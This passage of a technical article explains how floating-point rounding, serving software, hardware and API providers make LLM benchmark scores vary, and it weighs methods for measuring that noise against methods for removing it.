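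The changes in probability are small too. At a temperature of 1, the typical BF16 shift of 0.063 logits between GPUs changes the probabilities of two equally likely tokens from 50% each to 51.6% and 48.4%. A long answer contains many such small shifts, but there is no obvious reason for them to favour correct answers over wrong ones.

Yuan and colleagues warn that researchers who ignore rounding when they report standard deviations risk "severely overestimating a model's true uncertainty", because the figures combine rounding error with the model's own variation. If each run uses a new seed, the overestimate should be slight, since the total variance would be nearly the same without rounding errors.

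The exception is a platform shift, which changes the expected score itself. For an average over K sampled runs on one platform, the variance is

Var(average score) = variance of the expected score between platforms + (sampling variance of one run)/K.

Subtracting the sampling variance from the measured variance gives an estimate of the shifts between platforms. For example, Yuan and colleagues ran AIME'24 64 times in BF16 on each of six configurations. Sampling alone would give the six averages a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, as estimated earlier.

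| Model | Measured spread | Estimated shift | 95% upper limit for the shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 points | 0 | about 0.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.88 points | 0.5 points | about 2 points |

For the Qwen model, the subtraction gives a negative variance because the measured spread is smaller than sampling noise alone would be expected to produce. The best estimate is therefore zero. The upper limits are high because six configurations are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. The data are consistent with no shift, but they do not rule out one large enough to matter.

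### How many runs and how many questions?

With greedy decoding and a grade for each item, a few runs are enough to measure the spread. In the worked example, five perturbed runs of a model would usually put its numerical noise between 0.47 and 0.53 points. Real tests also have items that pass in, for example, 90% of runs, which makes the estimate somewhat less precise. If the evaluator had only the five overall scores, the usual formula for a standard deviation would give a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 1.4 points. Thirty overall scores would narrow that to between 0.4 and 0.7.

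Testing directly whether the gap changes sign takes more runs. The distribution-free method from Sohier and colleagues can compare two random results with each other, as well as one random result with a fixed value. The evaluator pairs each run of model A with a different run of model B and counts the reversals, which are pairs where the gap changes sign. As with label flips, 29 pairs without a reversal show with 95% confidence that the chance of a reversal is below 10%, and 299 pairs show that it is below 1%. Matching every run of one model with every run of the other produces more pairs, but the rule does not apply to them because pairs that share a run are not independent.

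A method that takes less compute is to estimate each item's pass rate from a few runs and simulate thousands of tests from those rates. Unlike the direct count, the simulation relies on the items being independent.

Random sampling greatly increases the number of runs needed to detect a numerical effect. Suppose a single run has sampling noise of 1.4 points and the evaluator wants to detect shifts of about 0.5 points. Averaging over 32 token seeds reduces the sampling noise to 0.25 points, and doing this for 30 noise seeds or configurations takes 960 runs per model. At 22 minutes per run, the time assumed earlier for a 14-billion-parameter model with perturbed layer outputs, one H100 would need about two weeks for each model. Most evaluators would do better to use that time to run additional questions.

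The number of questions usually limits what an evaluation can detect. Miller gives a formula for the number n needed to detect a true gap of d:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / d².

Here ω² is the variance of the difference between the two models' average grades on a question, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each model's grades across repeated answers to the same question. K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers each model gives per question. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the first bracket is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80.

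With greedy decoding, the σ² terms contain only numerical noise. In the worked example, σ² is 0.0125 for each model and ω² is 0.185. Detecting a true gap of 2 points then requires about 4,100 questions with one run of each model, or about 3,600 with unlimited runs, which would average out the numerical noise completely. With the test's 500 questions, the smallest detectable gap is about 5.7 points with one run of each model and 5.4 points with unlimited runs.

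## When does the estimate mislead?

Perturbed runs can give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. They measure how much a score varies when rounding errors are random, on one platform and at one virtual precision. On a real platform, the errors may all shift the score in the same direction, or the difference in scores may have nothing to do with rounding. Evaluators who can reach a model only through an API cannot perturb it.

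### Rounding errors that lean one way

Random rounding draws a new error each time, and these errors average zero, whereas ordinary rounding makes the same error whenever the same number comes up. According to *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026), ordinary errors also average zero if the numbers are spread evenly across the gaps between BF16 numbers. Numbers in the lower half of a gap round down and those in the upper half round up, so the errors cancel. But the numbers may not be spread evenly. For example, 1.005 lies between the BF16 numbers 1 and 1.0078 and always rounds up, with an error of 0.0028, while random rounding would sometimes round it down.

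In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) found errors of this kind in flash attention, an efficient way of computing attention. When they trained a small GPT-2 model in BF16, the rounding errors in one intermediate quantity repeatedly summed to a positive number. These errors accumulated in the model's weights until training collapsed, and a small change that removed the bias prevented the collapse. An evaluation doesn't update the weights, so errors can't accumulate in this way, but they can still be biased in the same direction on every item, which random errors would not reproduce. In Kaya's compressed model, for example, the fixed errors lowered compliance with jailbreaks far more than random errors of the same size did on average.

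A shift in scores doesn't affect a comparison if it moves both models equally. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, found a case where the shift was unequal. They ran three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with greedy decoding, first in Hugging Face's standard software and then in vLLM. Over 14 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 changed by an average of 0.001 or less. Qwen2.5's scores changed by an average of 0.025, so the gap between it and the other two models depended on the software.

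Masoudian and colleagues attribute the change to vLLM's different kernels. Rounding alone seems an unlikely cause, because three of the six tests have more than 10,000 questions each, and random flips would largely cancel out over that many. Their list of greedy decoding settings also omits the repetition penalty, one of the hidden defaults that Pape and colleagues found in another engine.

### Comparing the gap on two platforms

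Running both models on both platforms shows whether the gap between their scores changes. The following numbers are invented and start from the earlier example, in which model A passed 360 of 500 items and model B passed 350.

| Invented example | Platform 1 | Platform 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 360 (72.0%) | 358 (71.6%) |
| Model B | 350 (70.0%) | 361 (72.2%) |
| A's lead | +10 (+2.0 points) | −3 (−0.6 points) |

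The change in the lead is

(A₁ − B₁) − (A₂ − B₂) = 10 − (−3) = 13 items, or 2.6 points.

Perturbed runs on platform 1 had put the chance of B overtaking A at about 0.13%, but on platform 2 it is ahead.

To check whether numerical noise could cause such a change, the evaluator looks at the individual grades. Suppose that on platform 2, model A gains 5 items and loses 7, while model B gains 14 and loses 3, and that no item flips for both models. Of the 29 flips, 21 favour B (A's 7 losses and B's 14 gains). If each flip were equally likely to favour either model, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.4% of the time. This is good evidence of a platform shift, and most of it comes from model B's flips.

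Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) developed this kind of test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* for a single model that moves to a faster or more compressed set-up. It adapts McNemar's 1947 test, which ignores every item whose grade stays the same. When they compressed part of Llama 3.1 8B's attention, its accuracy fell by only 0.79 points over several benchmarks, but the probability of such an uneven split between newly wrong and newly right answers arising by chance was about 0.00002. Their version detects only declines, so finding shifts in either direction requires the two-sided version used here.

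The check needs many questions. If 2.5% of each model's grades flip between platforms, it takes about 3,900 questions to detect a 1-point change in the gap four times out of five. Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out questions whose grades are unlikely to flip, since these add computation but no information about a shift. They cut one large test, MMLU-Pro, nearly in half and kept most of the questions whose grades flipped.

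Pape and colleagues' results allow the same comparison with real data. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K with six programs and two types of GPU. Llama's lead, in percentage points, was:

| Program | H100 | L40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformers (the reference) | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| llama.cpp | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| vLLM | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| SGLang | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| LMDeploy | 11.0 | 11.5 |
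| Ollama | 12.4 | 11.6 |

Changing the GPU moved the lead by at most 1.3 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. If 4% of each model's grades flipped, noise would typically move the lead by 0.8 points, so these changes are not clear evidence of a real shift. Changing the program could double the lead, largely because Ollama applies hidden defaults and LMDeploy similarly adds an extra start token.

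The test also casts doubt on the reversal that Pape and colleagues found on GPQA, where DeepSeek overtook Qwen3 4B under LMDeploy. Qwen had a net loss of one correct answer out of 198, and DeepSeek had a net gain of five. These six changes in DeepSeek's favour would be significant at the 5% level only if no other grades flipped. But reasoning models such as DeepSeek often gave different answers on GPQA when the engine changed, so there were probably more flips, and noise could explain the reversal.

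### Too much noise, or too little

Setting the virtual precision t too low adds noise that the number format would not produce. The correct t depends on the format. For a common 8-bit format, *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the largest relative rounding error as 2⁻⁴, which corresponds to t = 4, compared with t = 8 for BF16. An evaluator who perturbs an 8-bit model at t = 8 therefore sets t too high and adds errors only a sixteenth as large as the format's own.

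The estimate also depends on where the noise is added. A textbook implementation of attention in BF16 rounds its intermediate results to BF16, while a fused implementation does the whole operation in one kernel and keeps those results in FP32. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, the two agreed when everything ran in FP32, but in BF16 they chose a different next token for 8.0% of prompts. Perturbing every step of attention at t = 8 imitates the textbook version, so it will exaggerate the noise in an evaluation that used a fused kernel. But noise at t = 24 may be far too small if the evaluator wants to know the effect of switching between the two implementations.

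A shift in the average score often reveals that t is too low. Random errors of a realistic size should correct some answers and spoil others, leaving the average about the same. In the worked example, the ordinary score was 72.0% and the perturbed runs would average 72.1%. An average of 69% would mean that the perturbation had made the model worse, as it did when DistilGPT-2 ran at t = 8.

When t is too high, the next rounding step removes the noise and the perturbed runs all match the ordinary one, as they would for a perfectly stable model. To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator can count how many stored values the perturbation changed, then lower t a few bits at a time until some tokens change. If changing the batch size flips grades but perturbing the arithmetic doesn't, the perturbation is too weak or misses the operations that cause the flips.

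Calibrating t against real platforms can also go wrong if they differ in more than rounding. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave different answers in Ollama and the reference program on 27% of GSM8K questions. An evaluator who chose t to match that figure would be using random errors to imitate a repetition penalty. Before calibrating, they should compare the exact tokens each platform sends to the model and all decoding settings.

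### When the cause is not rounding

For agents, the machine that runs the agent's commands can affect the score more than the machine that runs the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same tools under six resource settings. The strictest stopped any task that exceeded the recommended amount even briefly, and the loosest set no limit.

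The success rate was 6 points higher without a limit than under the strictest setting. The reason changed along the way:

- **Up to three times the recommended resources,** the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The score hardly changed, because most of the rescued attempts would have failed anyway.
- **Beyond that,** infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4. The agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software libraries.

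In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, the score was 1.54 points higher when the agent had five times as much memory. This result is weaker because sampling alone gives the difference a standard error of about 0.9 points, if p(1 − p) averages 0.1, as assumed earlier for coding agents. But the scores rose at every step, which supports a real effect.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points on agentic tests until the set-ups are documented and matched. This rule of thumb is based on a spread of just under 2 points across moderate resource settings, plus the usual statistical uncertainty of 1 to 2 points. A 4-point gap could still come from the set-up, since scores at the extreme settings differed by 6 points. Even matched resources can favour some models. On one statistics task, a strict memory limit favours models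 that write the mathematics themselves over those that begin by installing a standard set of Python packages, which exhausts the memory.

Perturbed runs on one set-up cannot reveal any of this, because every run has the same limits. An evaluator can find it by counting infrastructure errors separately from wrong answers and rerunning some tasks with much looser limits. Terminal-Bench has since used this method to set the limits in version 4.0, which gives every task eight hours. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or output tokens. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

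The tasks can also be faulty. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that when the developers repaired 28 tasks in May 2026, the largest gains came where outdated software, mismatched resources or unclear instructions had caused the failures.

Software that only wraps a model can have a similar effect. Masoudian and colleagues put LangChain, a popular toolkit, around a model running in Hugging Face's software. The weights and kernels were the same, but Llama 3.2's scores changed by 0.049 on average because LangChain handled the prompts differently.

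### Serving bugs and differences between providers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025:

- A routing error sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour.
- A faulty setting on Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer.
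- A compiler bug sometimes made the program miss the most probable tokens.

The compiler bug came to light after Anthropic fixed a rounding problem. Claude computed its probabilities in BF16, but the compiler moved some operations to FP32. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. Anthropic worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 it fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes. An evaluator who perturbed a correct copy of the model would not have seen these errors.

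Anthropic's own evaluations missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Such bugs are also hard to detect in an average score. If the success rate on misrouted requests had been 10 points lower than on others, the average would have fallen by 0.08 points at first and by 1.6 points in the worst hour, both within the noise of a 500-item test.

The same open-weight model can score very differently depending on which company hosts it. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The median over 32 runs was 93.3% at six providers, 80.0% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at a company that served a compressed version. Azure's older version of vLLM ignored the requested reasoning effort and always used the medium setting. After Microsoft fixed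 this, Azure's score rose to 93.3% within days.

Large differences between providers remain. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, began comparing providers with its own deployment of the official weights. On a test of how well gpt-oss-120b uses software tools, some providers scored 22%, while the reference deployment scored 37%. The causes the company lists include how providers read and format tool calls, limits on answer length, and less reasoning at the same setting. Overall results for the 15 providers in its *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* ranged from 78% to 104% of the reference. For another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, most providers matched the reference.

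Artificial Analysis repeats each test 3 to 25 times and checks whether a provider's result differs from the reference by more than the variation between repeats. An evaluator could use perturbed runs of the reference in the same way.

### Models behind an API

An outside evaluator cannot change the arithmetic of a model behind an API and can only repeat the same requests. *Same Prompt, Different Answer* reports 4,104 experiments with greedy decoding and fixed seeds. Models behind APIs reproduced their own output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models on local machines.

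Grades and labels vary less than text, but they still vary. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, asked eight models to classify sentences from British party manifestos, 100 times per sentence. They used OpenRouter, a service that forwards each request to one of many hosting companies. Depending on the model, 26% to 92% of sentences got the same label every time. On the researchers' own hardware, the labels never changed at temperature zero.

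Agreement over 100 calls is a strict standard. A sentence that gets the less common label in only 1% of calls has a 63% chance of getting mixed labels in 100 calls, although two calls disagree on it only 2% of the time. For five of the eight models, most of the variation arose within single providers, so choosing one provider does not remove it.

This variation mixes several causes. Server load changes the batch size and therefore the rounding. Routing may send the next request to another type of chip or to a misconfigured server. The provider may also update the model or its software without notice. The total variation is useful for estimating how much a score is likely to change if somebody repeats the test through the same API under similar conditions, but it does not show how much of that change comes from rounding.

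The calls are also not independent draws. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Ten calls in a row may therefore agree closely and all be wrong in the same way. *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider might invalidate your…*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains why a large sample doesn't solve this. If the baseline runs on Monday at one provider and the new method runs on Tuesday at a better one, the method will seem to have helped no matter how many questions are asked.

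The post gives an example from safety research. A 2025 paper by Arun Jose reported that reasoning models sometimes write reasoning that people cannot read. When another researcher repeated the work, the same model's ability and the readability of its reasoning varied greatly between providers. Jose accepted that bad set-ups had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims.

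Evaluators can at least design the test so that these effects fall on both models. They can alternate between the models question by question, spread the repeats over several days, and include a fixed set of questions each time to detect updates. Pape and colleagues also recommend recording the date, the provider and any version code that the API returns. Alternating helps most when the same provider runs both models, because different providers have separate loads and updates.

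Repeated calls can also show whether an API still serves the expected model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests whether a sample of answers from the API and a sample from the reference weights could come from the same distribution. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even its wrong answers are repeatable. It measures how much the reference varies by itself and flags only larger differences. In tests, it detected all 155 model substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. It also flagged 7 of 28 commercial services.

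These tests cannot isolate rounding. *DiFR* (2025) points out that they check only whether the answers fit the reference model's distribution. A flagged service may have compressed the model, changed a default or replaced the model. A small platform shift may also go unnoticed. If the model's weights are secret, the only reference is the provider's own service at an earlier date or on another cloud. To measure the effect of rounding, the evaluator would have to ask the provider to do the perturbed runs, or to repeat the test on a second type of chip.

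## Is it better to remove numerical noise than to measure it?

Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can try to remove the noise instead of measuring it. They can make the server add numbers in the same order every time, or use a number format precise enough that rounding seldom changes a token.

### Fixing the order of addition

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. When a model runs on one GPU, only three operations need such kernels, according to Thinking Machines Lab, because only these three add up many numbers:

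- Normalisation rescales each token's vector, which requires a sum over the whole vector. The batch-invariant kernel gives each vector to a single core. When there are fewer vectors than cores, an ordinary kernel may split the sums to keep every core busy, but this one leaves some cores idle.
- In matrix multiplication, each core computes all the sums for one tile of the output. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to fill a large GPU. An ordinary library would change its method here, but the batch-invariant kernel uses one tile size and one instruction for every shape. It is about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library.
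- Attention adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens. While a model is writing, the kernel often has to split this sum to keep the GPU busy. An ordinary kernel chooses the number of pieces to suit the load, for example four pieces of 250 for 1,000 tokens. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead, which gives three of 256 and one of 232 at any load.

Attention must also treat cached and new tokens alike. If a kernel works in blocks of 32, 128 tokens fill four blocks. But if 80 of them are already in the cache and the kernel handles those separately, the 80 take three blocks and the other 48 take two, which changes the order of addition. *Vosti* (2026) warns that a kernel can be batch-invariant and still give different results when the server reuses cached text. Many evaluations put the same worked examples before every question, so their servers reuse text constantly.

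### What the deterministic modes cost

Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B. This took 26 seconds with the default version of vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after the company improved the attention kernel.

Both vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, now have a deterministic mode built on such kernels. vLLM still labels its mode beta and gives no figure for the slowdown. LMSYS published figures for SGLang in 2025. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) and *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) report newer measurements, and each paper presents its own alternative to these modes.

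| Source | Deterministic mode and workload | Time compared with default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS | SGLang, 256 requests, 8-billion-parameter model | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, 4,096 requests, 8-billion-parameter model | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, all requests available at once, 8-billion-parameter model | about 1.2 times |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, various loads, models with 30 and 70 billion parameters | 1.6 to 6.3 times |
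| Qi and colleagues | vLLM, batches of four, models with 8 and 14 billion parameters | 2.2 to 2.5 times |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, various loads, models with 30 and 70 billion parameters | 2.8 to 10.3 times |

The largest slowdowns occurred when requests arrived faster than the server could answer them. An evaluation that submits all its questions at once is closer to the third row.

Detent and BlockLock avoid most of the slowdown by keeping the fast kernels. Detent fixes the few values that the server uses to choose between kernels, so the batch no longer affects the choice. After tuning for the workload, it takes 4% to 17% longer per token than the default. BlockLock fixes the shape of the batch by using the same number of requests each time and padding every prompt to a set length. This adds 5% to 7% to the running time in vLLM and less than 1% in a plain PyTorch program.

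Qi and colleagues also found variation that fixing the batch did not remove. On an H100, NVIDIA's cuDNN attention kernel gave different results for the same prompt even when the server processed it alone. At token 280, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single BF16 step, and another token then had the highest logit. The variation stopped when they switched that kernel off.

Sampling above temperature zero also needs repeatable random numbers. SGLang generates them from a seed attached to each request. Xin and colleagues found that this works when every request in the batch samples the same way. The seeded answers changed in all 20 of their tests where another request used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule. An evaluator should therefore not mix seeded requests with these other kinds on one server.

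### Checking tokens after writing them

LLM-42 lets the server write with ordinary kernels and corrects the result afterwards:

1. The server writes a few dozen tokens at full speed, in whatever batch it likes.
2. It runs the model over those tokens again in a single pass of fixed shape, which always adds in the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the second pass's token there, and discards the rest.
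4. It replaces the cached results with those from the second pass and continues writing.

Step 4 is necessary because two passes can produce the same token from slightly different numbers, and those numbers affect later tokens. The second pass is fast because the GPU can process many known tokens at once. Gond and colleagues had to recompute at most 11% of tokens.

LLM-42 is most useful on a shared server where only some requests need repeatable answers. In a test with 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode cut the server's output from 931 tokens per second to 415, while LLM-42 cut it only to 911. In an evaluation every request needs a repeatable answer, so this advantage disappears. Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang, and their figures imply that it ran at about 45% of default speed when every chat request in a set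 had to be repeatable. SGLang's own deterministic mode ran at 83%.

### Making the errors smaller

Running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before each multiplication, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers on MATH500 diverged when the batch size or number of GPUs changed.

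LayerCast makes changed tokens rare but doesn't rule them out. Even in full FP32, up to 30% of answers to the hardest programming test differed between at least two of the twelve configurations. The score is also for the model running with FP32 arithmetic, while most services run it in 16 bits or fewer.

Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast's matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100. None of the seven test cases gave the same bits on all three, because NVIDIA's library chose a different kernel for each GPU. Their own method, ReproFuse, uses only basic FP32 operations, whose results the IEEE 754 standard specifies exactly, and performs them in an order that depends only on the shape of the matrices. With ReproFuse, all seven cases matched bit for bit, and the model ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast.

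ReproFuse also avoids autotuning, in which software times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same autotuner on the three GPUs, it selected the same version for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the version selected for 1 of the 9 shapes, so restarting a server that autotunes could change its results.

### Which changes does each method cover?

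| Method | Server load | Number of GPUs | GPU type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | Yes | No | No |
| Detent | Yes | No | No |
| BlockLock | Yes, at one fixed batch size | No | No |
| LLM-42 | Yes | Not shown | No |
| LayerCast | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| ReproFuse | Matrix multiplications, in batches of up to 64 | Not tested | Matrix multiplications |

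"Usually" means that the chosen tokens tend to agree even though the underlying numbers differ. *CoRun* (2026) describes another family, tree-based invariant kernels. These add numbers in a fixed pattern within and between GPUs, so the agreement also holds when the number of GPUs changes.

Two types of GPU may run different kernels under the same deterministic setting. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the default attention kernel in this mode depends on the GPU's generation and maker. The setting also doesn't prevent software updates from changing the arithmetic, which they can do.

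### One repeatable result or many valid ones?

Thinking Machines Lab argues for removing the noise, and rejects as "defeatism" the view that small numerical differences can be dismissed because language models are random anyway. Developers tempted by that view may loosen the tolerance of a failing software test when the failure is a real bug.

The strongest evidence for removing numerical noise comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it has sampled. Training can collapse if the training software computes slightly different probabilities from the software that sampled the answers. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, the average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 with standard software, but reached 0.84 when the two programs matched bit for bit. Repeatability solves this problem because the programs only have to agree with each other.

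Salari and colleagues take the opposite view and favor measuring the noise in brain-imaging software. Many laboratories put an analysis in a container, a package that freezes a program and the system software around it. Salari and colleagues accept that containers make an analysis easier to rerun, but say that containers "only mask numerical instabilities", which return with the next security update. Since different systems perform equally valid operations, they would treat each result as one draw from a distribution, which they can estimate with their perturbed mathematical library.

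Xin and colleagues' results on GSM8K suggest that this argument also applies to language models. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the test's 1,319 questions at three levels of server load. With the default version of SGLang, 33 final answers changed with the load. The deterministic set-ups did not respond to load at all, but they disagreed with one another:

| Set-up | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Default SGLang, three loads | 1,236, 1,239 and 1,240 |
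| SGLang's deterministic mode | 1,235 |
| Detent, tuned for light load | 1,233 |
| Detent, tuned for heavier load | 1,242 |

The two Detent settings differ by 9 questions, or 0.7 percentage points, while the default's scores vary by only 4 questions. Differences this small are well within chance. But someone who used only one of the repeatable set-ups could get 1,233 every time, with no sign that an equally valid setting gives 1,242.

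In the earlier example of a 2-point gap, a deterministic server would return the same gap on every run, but that gap would be no closer to the average than the gap from one ordinary run. If deterministic mode doubles the running time, the evaluator could instead run the test twice at normal speed with different batch sizes and estimate the numerical noise from the labels that change between the two runs.

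For comparing models, Salari and colleagues have the better argument. Although Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, their advice also supports this position. They recommend that evaluators with enough compute sample several runs and report error bars, and that those limited to one greedy run use FP32.

A deterministic server is still a good base for measuring noise, because any difference between perturbed runs must come from the perturbation. Detent could supply random perturbations, since it permits about 1.6 million combinations of settings for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Many combinations give identical bits, but an evaluator could pick among them at random and get repeatable results from real kernels, although only on one type of GPU.

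Batch-invariant kernels removed all 22 label flips in Kadadekar's rerun, but they protect users of a deployed system only if the service uses them too. Otherwise, the safety test runs each harmful prompt under one order of addition, while users' requests are processed under many.

The case for freezing the hardware and software setup is clearest when one group wants to reproduce another's score. Cankaya got bit-for-bit identical results from different physical cards of the same GPU model when the software, number format and number of GPUs also matched, so a second group can rent the hardware it needs.

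| Purpose | Method |
| --- | --- |
| Checking a code change | If the change should not affect the arithmetic, use a deterministic mode and look for any difference in the output. If it does affect the arithmetic, check whether the new score lies within the spread of perturbed runs of the old version. |
| Comparing two models | Run both models under perturbation or on several real configurations, and spend any remaining budget on more questions. |
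| Certifying a refusal rate for a deployed system | Test with the service's own hardware and kernels over its normal range of loads, and repeat the riskiest prompts. One frozen run per prompt is enough only if the service is deterministic in the same way and uses greedy decoding. |
| Reproducing another group's score | Match the GPU model, number of GPUs, software versions, number format and prompts, and use the same deterministic mode or identical batches. If that is impossible, compare the difference in scores with the spread of perturbed runs. |
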